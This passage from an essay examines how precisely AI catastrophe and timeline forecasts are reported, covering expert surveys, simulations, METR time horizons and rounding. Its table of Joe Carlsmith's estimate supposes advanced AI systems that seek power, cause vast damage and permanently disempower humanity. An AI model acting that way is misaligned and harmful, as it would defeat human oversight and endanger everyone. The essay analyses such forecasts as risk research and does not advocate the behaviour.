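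The tournament's confidence intervals can also mislead, because they show how much a group's median might vary with a different sample of similar people, not how unsure each person was. For total extinction risk by 2100, the upper end of the 95 percent interval was only two to five times the lower end, depending on the group. A commenter on the institute's announcement adds that rounding may have narrowed the intervals. If many people near the middle all say 1 percent, the median stays at 1 percent even when some of them are left out, so the group's estimate can look more exact.

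How the institute asked the question affected the answers far more than rounding them would. When it asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median answer was 5 percent. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was roughly a million times lower. One of the institute's employees thought that the format affected the tournament's participants less, because experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even an effect a thousandth as large would be much bigger than the difference between 0.38 and 0.4.

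In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Readers can't yet settle such disagreements by checking whose forecasts have been right. A later study of a forecasting tournament found no meaningful relationship between experts' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

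The research organization AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group, researchers who publish on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that their median date for human-level AI was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. The median moved by 14 years between the two surveys, although a date such as 2047 looks precise to the year. In the 2022 survey, the median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, was 5 percent. Only about 17 percent of the researchers invited had responded, and those most concerned about AI may have been more likely to respond. The survey also required each person's probabilities for the possible outcomes to add up to 100. Someone who thought extinction was a one-in-a-million event would have had to enter 0.0001 and adjust the other answers to fit, which encouraged rounding.

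### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. It gives the experts' median forecast for AGI as 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

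Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. The panel first estimated the chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median was 80 percent. Panelists then estimated when this would happen if it did. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall forecast of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The date by which AGI is more likely than not therefore falls between 2050 and 2065. A reader who worries about whether 2050 should be 2049 or 2051 could miss the much larger difference made by this condition.

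Superforecasters gave the same 80 percent and a median year of 2047, which also implies a chance of about 40 percent by then. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that 33 superforecasters in 2022 put the chance of AGI by 2048 at 25 percent. The two surveys defined AGI differently, so the rise from 25 to about 40 percent is only approximate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's newest catastrophe estimates, from May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance that AI causes the deaths of over 10 percent of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate assuming AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and another assuming it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

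| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The experts' estimate for the century depends mainly on which scenario they imagine, so a single overall estimate also requires the probability of each scenario.

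The first LEAP survey, in 2025, asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality. The average expert's answer was 23 percent, but the report originally said that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030. A panelist could be certain that progress would be slow and still expect 23 percent of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording in November 2025 after readers pointed out the mistake. In December, the technology commentator Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still wrote that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance".

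Press coverage can also leave out how a study defines catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in several rounds and found that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reported the result to a wider audience. Without the definitions, the MIT figure looks far more pessimistic than LEAP's estimate of 0.08 to 1 percent by 2030. LEAP counts only events that kill over 800 million people, while MIT also counts a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or a severe loss of something intangible such as privacy.

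Another LEAP question comes closer to MIT's definition and covers an event in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. That implies a chance of about 15 percent by 2031, which is not far from MIT's figures. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two groups may therefore come from defining "catastrophe" differently.

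MIT's count of 18 is also less exact than it looks. A risk with an average estimate of 10.1 percent counts towards it, but one with 9.9 percent does not. These averages are means, so a few very high answers can raise them.

### Simulations with a million runs

A simulation can produce any number of digits. If a program draws its inputs at random a million times and AI causes a catastrophe in 370,214 of the runs, it will report a risk of 37.0214 percent. The standard error, from the same formula as for drawing balls from an urn, is √(0.37 × 0.63/1,000,000), or about 0.05 percentage points. With only 100 runs, it would be about 5 points.

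The extra runs show more exactly what the program's assumptions imply, but they don't make those assumptions more accurate. If the program uses a 74 percent chance that advanced AI arrives by 2050 and a 50 percent chance that it then causes a catastrophe, the result will be close to 37 percent. If the first number should have been 54 percent, the right answer is 27 percent. That ten-point difference is about 200 times the standard error. Readers may still trust the extra digits, as consumers did when an AI gave precise figures.

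The best-known simulations of AI timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In 2025, a pseudonymous critic found several errors in the group's model and published a long critique. The main correction would have moved the median date for a "superhuman coder" back by about nine months. The group thanked the critic and paid $500, but denied that the errors made the model bad. The change is modest for a forecast that covers many years, but it means the median can't be treated as accurate to the month.

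The group has changed its inputs by more than that based on its own judgment. One input is the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that an AI must be able to complete before it can automate coding. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that one of its forecasters had cut his median for this input from 3 years to 1 year because one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Updating on new evidence is reasonable, but no number of runs could have shown that the input would change so much.

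Small differences between reasonable inputs can also add up. In mid-2026, the group's forecasters were estimating how quickly AI was increasing the speed of coding. Surveys of Anthropic's staff had suggested that AI made them four times as fast, or three times faster than their original speed. The extra speed was doubling every 3.5 months by one estimate and every 5 by another. The level needed to automate coding was 20 times the original speed by the forecasters' judgment, and 32 times in the median case of their full model. The number of doublings needed is log₂(19/3), or about 2.7, for the lower level and log₂(31/3), or about 3.4, for the higher one. Starting from a fourfold speed, the four combinations give these waiting times:

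| Extra speed doubles every | Time to reach 20 times | Time to reach 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 5 months | 13 months | 17 months |

This is much simpler than the group's model, but the longest wait is still almost twice the shortest, and none of the inputs is unreasonable.

The group's most precise-sounding estimate dates from December 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just announced that the company was delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the group's modelling put the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he and his colleagues think is slightly too low.

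The difference between two dates can be easier to estimate than either date, so a delay of 2 to 3 days can be a reasonable estimate even if it sounds too exact for an event whose date is uncertain by years. Suppose one run of a model puts dangerous capabilities in March 2028 without the delay, and three days later with it. Another run, with more pessimistic assumptions, puts them in 2033 without the delay, and two days later with it. The date changes by about five years between runs, but the length of the delay changes by only one day. The main weakness of such an estimate is that every run may leave out something important, such as a rival slowing down because Anthropic did.

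The estimate also depends on Lifland's assumption that Anthropic's other research continues during those six weeks. By comparison, the group estimates that waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, if the company kept to this throughout. Waiting 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Lifland describes the two-month estimate as highly uncertain and the middle of a wide distribution.

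Amodei himself calls the delay "very substantial", as quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two descriptions are compatible, since six weeks can erase much of a company's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

### METR's measured time horizons

Many timeline forecasts rely on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organization first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, and then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the model's horizon and *b* the steepness of the curve,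 the curve can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon is shorter and also depends on the steepness, *b*. It is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon when *b* is 1 and half when *b* is 2.

The fitted curve gives an exact number even when the data leave it very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is over 12 times the bottom. That is about 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the long-run pace Cotra describes, slightly under two doublings a year. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that she doesn't take the specific number literally, because the tests contain few very long tasks and researchers have often guessed how long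 those would take a person.

The measurement was still informative despite this uncertainty. In January, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Less than two months later, she considered that forecast much too conservative. The estimate of 12 hours was too rough to justify its second digit, but it was good enough for her to see that she had underestimated the pace.

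In January, METR (2026) narrowed the intervals for recent models by increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and those lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But the intervals only partly reflect uncertainty about the method. The table shows how much other choices or errors could change the time horizons, according to a March 2026 note by METR and a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*.

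| Change | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the length of tasks at eight hours | 50% horizons fall by 10–15% | METR |
| Correct the model used for 80% horizons | They perhaps rise by 20%, but anything from 0 to 50% is plausible | METR |
| Include people's failed attempts at the tasks | Horizons rise by 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |
| Allow for a systematic error in human times as large as the differences between people | Horizons rise or fall by a factor of 2.3 | ErnestScribbler |

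These doubts also apply to a figure from May 2026, when METR measured an 80 percent horizon for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute reported it as "3 hours and 6 minutes". Raising it by 20 percent would give about 3 hours 43 minutes, and raising it by 50 percent would give 4 hours 39 minutes, so the six minutes are not meaningful. The LEAP experts had predicted a longest horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the measurement is too rough to show whether Mythos had already reached that in May.

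The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every horizon twice as long doesn't change the doubling time, because it cancels out when one horizon is divided by another. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would not cancel out. This could have happened if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

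METR's method assumes that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes people makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without that assumption and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a steady doubling time may hide an uneven rate of improvement.

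Fitting the data differently can produce an absurd estimate with three significant figures. One online post is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. That is about 840,000 years, which nobody would mistake for a finding about Claude, but the same arithmetic would attract no attention if it had produced 444 minutes. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

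### Personal judgments

Some of the most influential catastrophe estimates are deliberately round. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 6 overall and 1 in 10 from AI. He wrote that his numbers were meant "to show the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability".

Other people added digits afterwards. A public spreadsheet of such estimates converts Ord's 1 in 6 into 17 percent, then into an annual risk of 0.19 percent and a risk per century of 17.00 percent. It also converts the median from a poll at a 2008 conference, which was a 19 percent chance of extinction by 2100. Because 2100 was 92 years away, the spreadsheet extends the estimate to a full century and gets 20.47 percent. The conversion makes estimates for different periods comparable and its arithmetic is correct, but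 nobody at the conference estimated the risk to a hundredth of a percentage point.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reached his estimate by multiplying six probabilities for the period up to 2070, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build advanced AI that plans and acts strategically, at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
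| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The exact product of Carlsmith's six inputs is 5.1376 percent, which he reported as roughly 5. Even that single digit is uncertain, because the inputs are all multiples of five and each could stand for anything within 2.5 points. The product would be 3.9 percent if all six were at the bottom of those ranges and 6.6 percent if all were at the top. Errors of judgment could easily be larger than these rounding errors. Lowering the first five inputs by ten points gives 1.8 percent, and raising them by ten gives 12 percent.

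Carlsmith himself changed his estimate by about that much. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives his final estimate as over 10 percent, and notes that reviewers who used the same steps reached different results. A summary of the 2022 tournament attributes a figure of about 14 percent to him. That is the product of only the first four steps, which the summary used because they come closer to the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. The figures of 5, 10 and 14 percent under Carlsmith's name differ because they come from different dates and different questions.

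The same overview of extinction estimates lists 20 percent for the AI researcher Paul Christiano and 19 percent for Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys. By the reasoning of many participants in the precision experiments, Grace should seem better informed because her figure looks more precise. She may be, but the figure's precision isn't evidence of that without an account of how she arrived at it.

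Lists of AI forecasts leave out people who never publish a number. FutureSearch charts when various researchers expect AI to automate most cognitive labour, with a median and an approximate interval for each. The chart covers people who have published at least two precise forecasts, and FutureSearch notes that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions. The chart shows how individual views change, but it may exaggerate how willing the field as a whole is to name a date.

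For very low or very high probabilities, the number of digits depends mostly on notation. When pressed for a number in 2021, the philosopher David Thorstad put the risk from AI by 2070 at 0.00002 percent. That figure has only one significant digit and equals 1 in 5 million, though it looks exact. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, and press reports in 2024 gave his estimate as either 99.9 percent or 99.999999 percent.

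A 99.999999 percent chance of catastrophe has eight significant figures, but it is the same as a 1 in 100 million chance of survival, which has one. The extra nines still matter, because 99.9 percent leaves humanity a 1 in 1,000 chance of survival, which is 100,000 times better. To justify the longer figure with a track record, a forecaster would have to make hundreds of millions of equally confident predictions and be wrong only a few times.

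## What the findings imply for reporting AI forecasts

Psychologists have tested how people respond to precise numbers when haggling over houses, choosing advisers and reading about cancer, but nobody seems to have shown people more and less precise versions of the same AI forecast. A forecaster deciding whether to publish 37 or 40 percent therefore has to judge which of the existing results apply to her readers.

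### Which results carry over

How best to report an AI forecast depends largely on who reads it and where the figure comes from. In the table, "tested" means a study used risks or other probabilities, though not about AI. "Extrapolated" means the evidence comes from prices, distances or other quantities, and "contradicted" means a relevant experiment found something else.

| Reader | Source of the figure | Prediction | Status |
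|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | Named expert | She seems surer of her estimate if she writes 37 instead of 40 | Extrapolated from answers about distances |
| Layperson | Named expert | Readers move their own estimates further towards a precise figure | Extrapolated from an experiment on advice |
| Specialist | Named expert | Needless digits make her seem less competent, unless she explains them | Extrapolated from professional negotiators |
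| Layperson | Computer program | Digits have no effect, because nobody chose them | Contradicted by Kim and colleagues |
| Layperson | Online risk calculator | Extra decimals make the estimate more believable | Contradicted by the study of kidney cancer risks |
| Layperson | News report with no named forecaster | Digits do not affect how confident the source seems | Tested once, in a small survey about health messages |

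Warnings about false precision mostly concern laypeople who read a named expert's figure. The evidence for these warnings is reasonable, but it comes from studies of quantities that an expert could know exactly. Readers may doubt that anyone could know the chance of an AI catastrophe to the nearest percentage point. Readers of AI forecasts also often know the forecaster's job and employer, and may already agree or disagree with her, so the precision of her number probably matters less than in experiments where people judge strangers' estimates.

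The car salespeople were suspicious of a price in cents because of their experience of bargaining, not their knowledge of cars. By analogy, the specialists who are suspicious of needless digits should be those who have read many forecasts, whether or not they know much about AI. Tournament forecasters often use whole percentages, so 37% would look ordinary to them, while 37.02% might look like a beginner's mistake. An AI researcher who rarely reads forecasts may respond to both numbers much as an amateur would.

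In experiments on computers, Zhang and Schwarz found no precision effect for averaged prices, but Kim and colleagues found one for an AI's recommendations. A simulation of AI timelines partly resembles both cases. It calculates its result, but a named team chose the inputs and published the answer, so readers may attribute the precision to the team. Mentioning a million simulated futures may impress readers further even if the inputs are wrong, as the car seller's story about an expert's valuation impressed salespeople.

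News reports can attribute a figure to the wrong person. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) describes how the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other papers covered the group's new forecasts. Several compared 2027, the year the group had once thought most likely, with a newer figure of a different kind, the output of a model with median inputs. They also implied that this output was the view of Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* project, although the inputs came from his colleague Eli Lifland.

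These mistakes matter much more than rounding. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Anyone who started from 2027 would overstate the delay by a year. Lifland's median was four years later than Kokotajlo's, so confusing the two men could add another four years. A forecaster can guard against these mistakes by putting her name, the event and the kind of figure in the same sentence as the number, since a journalist may copy only that sentence.

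### What rounding costs

Rounding whole percentages to the nearest ten discards half of their information, by the usual measure, but that half is much less useful than the half that remains. Picking out one of 100 options takes 6.6 bits, or yes-no answers, and picking out one of 10 takes 3.3. But if the chance of an event is 37 percent, forecasting 40 adds only 0.0009 to the expected Brier score.

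Suppose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Compared with reporting the exact probabilities, always saying 50 percent adds an average of 1/12, or about 0.083, to a forecaster's expected Brier score. Rounding the exact probabilities to the nearest 10 percent adds only 0.1²/12, or about 0.0008. Knowing each probability to the nearest 10 percent therefore removes 99 percent of the avoidable error, leaving 1 percent for all further digits to remove.

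Rounding affects small probabilities differently. The superforecasters' median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent. The table shows what happens if that is the true risk and someone publishes a rounder figure. The expected deaths are for a population of 8 billion, and the logarithmic score uses natural logarithms.

| Published figure | Expected deaths it implies | Added to expected Brier score | Added to expected logarithmic loss |
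|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 30 million | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4% | 32 million | 0.00000004 | 0.000005 |
| 1% | 80 million | 0.000038 | 0.0025 |
| 0% | None | 0.000014 | Infinite |

Rounding a small risk can do harm even if it barely changes the Brier score. Rounding 0.38 percent to 0.4 changes little, but rounding it to 1 multiplies the risk by 2.6, and rounding it to 0 removes the risk. 0 gets a better Brier score than 1, because it is closer to 0.38 in percentage points. But a government deciding how much to spend on prevention should prefer 1, because 1 would lead it to spend too much and 0 would lead it to spend nothing.

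Forecasters should round small probabilities to significant figures rather than to whole percentages. Rounding to one significant figure changes a number by at most about a third, as when 0.15 becomes 0.2, and rounding to two changes it by at most about 5 percent. For probabilities close to 100 percent, forecasters should round the chance that the event will not happen in the same way.

The stage at which a forecaster rounds also affects the result. If Carlsmith had rounded each of his six inputs to the nearest 10 percent before multiplying them, rounding fives up, he would have got 6.3 percent instead of 5.1. Rounding only the final result gives 5 percent.

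### When round numbers help readers

Rounding a number can give readers a more accurate idea of the exact figure. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) ran a preregistered experiment in which 1,047 people read three short news stories containing six important numbers. One group read, for example, that the University of California had admitted 28,752 of 41,282 transfer applicants, while the other read that it had admitted 30,000 of 40,000.

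Participants then tried to recall the numbers and to calculate new ones from memory, such as the percentage of applicants admitted. In both groups, an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 percent of the precise value. People who had seen only round numbers did much better, even though this rule put them at a disadvantage.

| Task | Correct after precise numbers | Correct after round numbers |
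|---|---|---|
| Recalling the numbers | 49% | 68% |
| Estimating new numbers from them | 27% | 60% |

People who had seen round numbers were also slightly faster, and their estimates more often matched the numbers they had recalled. Precise numbers therefore seem to have been harder both to remember and to calculate with.

The researchers adjusted the figures so that rounding never pushed an answer outside the 10 percent margin. The round figures for the university, for example, give an admission rate of 75 percent, which is just close enough to the 69.65 percent given by the precise ones. With other numbers, readers could remember a round figure perfectly and still be wrong by a third. Participants also had to remember counts of four to six digits without looking back at them. A figure like 37 percent has only two digits, so 40 percent may be hardly any easier to remember.

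The result probably applies better to figures such as 2.13 or 20.47 percent. It agrees with the kidney cancer study, in which people remembered a whole number better than one with decimals. But rounding does not prevent every mistake. Many wrong answers had the right first digit but the wrong number of zeros, such as 4,000 for 40,108. A reader could similarly misremember 0.4 percent as 4 percent.

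Nguyen and colleagues also asked 72 people how far a newspaper should round large numbers. In about 80 percent of ratings, participants approved of keeping two or three digits before the zeros, whether the number measured money, people or distance. People may therefore accept more rounding than many forecast writers use, though the researchers didn't ask about probabilities.

### Rounding to avoid claiming knowledge

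Toby Ord's estimates are the best-known example of deliberate rounding. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said it would have been almost irresponsible to write a whole book about existential risks and describe them only in words. If he just called a risk "serious", readers couldn't tell whether he meant one in a million, like the risk of dying on a drive to the shops, or something much higher. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) adds that some people avoid numbers because they don't want to be pinned down, but that he would "love to be pinned down" so that others can correct him. The experiment in which senders used vague words to exaggerate suggests that he is sometimes right about why people avoid numbers.

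His odds range from 1 in 10 for AI to 1 in a billion for an exploding star. Rounding to whole percentages would turn most of the list into zeros, but rounding to the nearest power of ten, or to the nearest halfway point between two powers, keeps the differences he cares about. He warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, so his 1 in 10 for AI covers about 3 to 30 percent.

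*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an online review, says that even allowing for an error of a factor of three is surprisingly certain for such a subject. A reader of the review points out that this factor may come from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between two powers of ten is √10, or about 3.2, times the lower one, so rounding to the nearest power of ten can put an estimate off by a factor of about three before any error of judgment. Forecasters can overstate what they know with round odds as well as with decimals.

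Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, go further and argue that governments should not rely on such estimates. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a reliable theory or her own record. Insurers have data on past accidents, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones. Human extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no established theory, and a good record of forecasting elections is little evidence that someone can forecast extinction. That leaves the forecaster's intuition, and stating it as a number makes it look better founded.

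Narayanan and Kapoor add that policymakers then turn these "pseudo-precise numbers" back into vague feelings. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom from AI at only 15 percent. They would call someone an optimist only if that person's estimate were about a thousand times lower.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can estimate the risk, rounding does not help, because 10 percent is as unfounded as 11.3. But leaving out the number does not remove the guess, since a government that ignores the risk is acting as if it were small. Critics can also question "10 percent" more easily than "serious". A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably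 make the danger worse.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments is that track records cannot reveal who exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never says less than 1 percent. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion questions for the first forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better Brier score.

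Most of those questions are needed because the two forecasters answer different sets, which adds luck to the comparison. If both forecasters answer the same questions, their scores differ only when the true probability is below 1 percent. The average difference per question is then 0.01³/3, or about 0.00000033, with a standard deviation of 0.01²/√3, or about 0.000058. About 80,000 questions would be enough, including about 800 on rare events. Most people will never answer that many, but a large project might. It is much harder to answer the objection that skill at predicting other rare events may not extend to extinction.

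Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful to governments, and they ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, not to stop publishing. If experienced readers react like the car salespeople, an explanation would also make precise figures look less odd to them. The explanation should therefore let readers check the inputs, not merely assure them that a method exists.

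### Keeping the digits and saying how firm they are

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2020) argues that forecasters should give their best guess without rounding it, such as 37 percent, and express doubt by saying how resilient the guess is, meaning how little they expect further evidence or thought to change it. In one of his examples, someone puts the chance of a famine in South Sudan at 12 percent and says that another five hours of work would probably move the estimate by 6 points.

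Lewis argues that readers of a bare "10 percent" can't tell whether the speaker means exactly 10 or something near it, and that readers of "roughly 10 percent" can't tell whether 30 is possible. Rounding also introduces an error that others may carry into their own calculations. An analyst who starts from 10 percent instead of 12 will underestimate the benefit of preventing famine by a sixth. Nobody can reliably tell 42 percent from 43, but the extra digit may still be right slightly more often than chance.

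He also says that rounding should never make forecasts more accurate. The tournament data contain a small exception, where rounding improved the lowest probabilities from ordinary forecasters. But those forecasters were probably overconfident, and any correction for overconfidence would have helped, so the exception is a weak argument for round numbers.

A more serious objection is that readers may remember the 12 and forget the qualification. One critic of the proposal imagined telling a man in a pub that the chance of famine in Sudan was 12.4 percent. The man would take her for an expert, even if she knew nothing about Sudan. Lewis replied that if listeners are going to anchor on whatever number they hear, it might as well be the most accurate one. This answers the worry about anchoring, but listeners may still think the speaker knows more than she does.

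The experiment on salting icy roads gives Lewis some indirect support, because hedging words did not affect people's confidence in their decisions when the forecast also gave an explicit range. However, people have seen many temperature forecasts turn out right or wrong.

Some experts would find even Lewis's approach too exact. According to *Communicating Uncertainty*, they avoid stating their uncertainty because doing so seems to convey more precision than they can justify. A forecaster who thinks "6 points" is too exact can say "several points", which Lewis accepts. She can also use a hedge that gives a direction, such as "just under 40 percent". *Hedging and rounding in numerical expressions* (2013) notes that such phrases can make a number more precise.

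Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes to replace the single probability. He imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. She could give three different answers about the next roll:

- Belief, the share of sides that she knows have a star, is 1/6.
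- Plausibility, the share of sides that could have one, is 4/6.
- Probability, if the hidden sides are like those she has seen, is 1/3.

The gap between belief and plausibility measures a forecaster's ignorance. Lohn applies this to AI by dividing an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Two experts could both give a probability of 25 percent, one with a split of 25, 75 and 0 percent and the other with 0.1, 0.3 and 99.6 percent. The first thinks she understands the risk well, while the second has almost no evidence but leans three to one against a catastrophe.

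A policymaker would want to know which of these experts she was talking to, but the proposal replaces one doubtful number with three. An expert who cannot justify the 7 in 37 is unlikely to be able to justify the 6 in 99.6. She may do better with Lohn's simpler suggestion of asking how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, because an expert can answer those questions in words.

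### Fitting the digits to the reader

The right number of digits may also depend on the audience. An online discussion among forecasters began with a prediction market on whether a randomly chosen person could name seven species of dinosaur. One bidder thought the chance was 30 percent in ordinary circumstances and 60 percent in unusual ones, such as someone coaching the whole group. The bidder gave the unusual circumstances a weight of 5 percent and calculated 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 60, or 31.5 percent, but felt obliged to bid 30 because 31.5 sounded too confident.

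Rounding a bid in a market is a mistake, because a bid is an offer to trade, not a claim to knowledge. In conversation, as one participant pointed out, a speaker whose best estimate is 31.5 may have to choose between saying 31.5, which misleads people about her confidence, and saying 30, which misleads them about her estimate. Rounding an AI forecast usually changes the estimate very little, so a forecaster who can give only one number should generally round.

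In another example from the discussion, one astronaut tosses a mysterious coin 1,000 times, gets 531 heads and reports a 50 percent chance of heads. A second astronaut never finds the coin and also reports 50 percent. No choice of digits can show which estimate is firmer, so each astronaut has to state separately how firm the estimate is.

*Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, a guide for analysts, likewise advises them to consider what their audience knows and what it needs to decide. But a public forecast has several audiences, and a figure meant for specialists can appear in a newspaper the next day. Publishing the rounded and unrounded versions together is therefore safer. The summary might say "about 40 percent, and I could easily be persuaded of anything from 25 to 55", while a table for specialists gives the unrounded 37 percent, the inputs and the method.

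Rounding a date is not enough to show how uncertain a forecast is. Ord (2026), in *broad timelines*, discusses Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that is at least as good as top human experts at almost all mental tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks that if Kokotajlo said "4 years", almost everyone would hear "between 3 and 5 years".

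The calendar experiment by Zhang and Schwarz suggests that a finer unit would make this worse, so "48 months" or "December 2030" would probably sound even firmer. This is an extrapolation, because their participants judged a construction project, and builders normally plan a completion date.

Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential terms. The forecast gives a 28 percent chance that such AI arrives in the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after that and 24 percent for later. These figures are precise to the percentage point, yet they clearly show how uncertain the date is. Readers can probably learn more about a forecaster's doubt from the spread of the forecast than from how round its numbers are.

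Ord suggested telling general audiences that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another participant in the discussion of his essay preferred a median with the 25th and 75th percentiles, which American universities use to report admitted students' test scores. A third thought that even three numbers would confuse most of his friends. Nobody has tested these wordings against each other.

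### An experiment with AI forecasts

Researchers could test whether the digits in an AI forecast matter by giving people the same short argument that AI might cause a catastrophe this century, but with an estimate of either 37, 40 or 43 percent. Using precise figures both above and below the round one would separate the effect of the digits from the effect of a higher or lower risk, as Janiszewski and Uy did with the price of a television. Varying the source of the forecast as well would help to explain any effect of the digits.

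A third of participants would read that the estimate came from a named researcher, and a third that it came from her simulation. The rest would read a news report attributing it to unnamed experts. Half of each group would also read that new evidence could easily move the estimate by 15 points.

Participants would give their own estimate before and after reading, so that researchers could calculate how much weight they gave to the forecast. They would also rate how much the source knew and how sure it was, and try to recall the figure a day later. The competing theories predict different results:

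- If precise figures help only the named researcher, readers are probably reasoning about why a person chose those digits.
- If people stay closer to precise figures from all three sources, without thinking that any source knows more, scale granularity becomes more plausible.
- If the sentence about new evidence removes the effect, Lewis's advice is sound. If the effect remains, the case for rounding is stronger.

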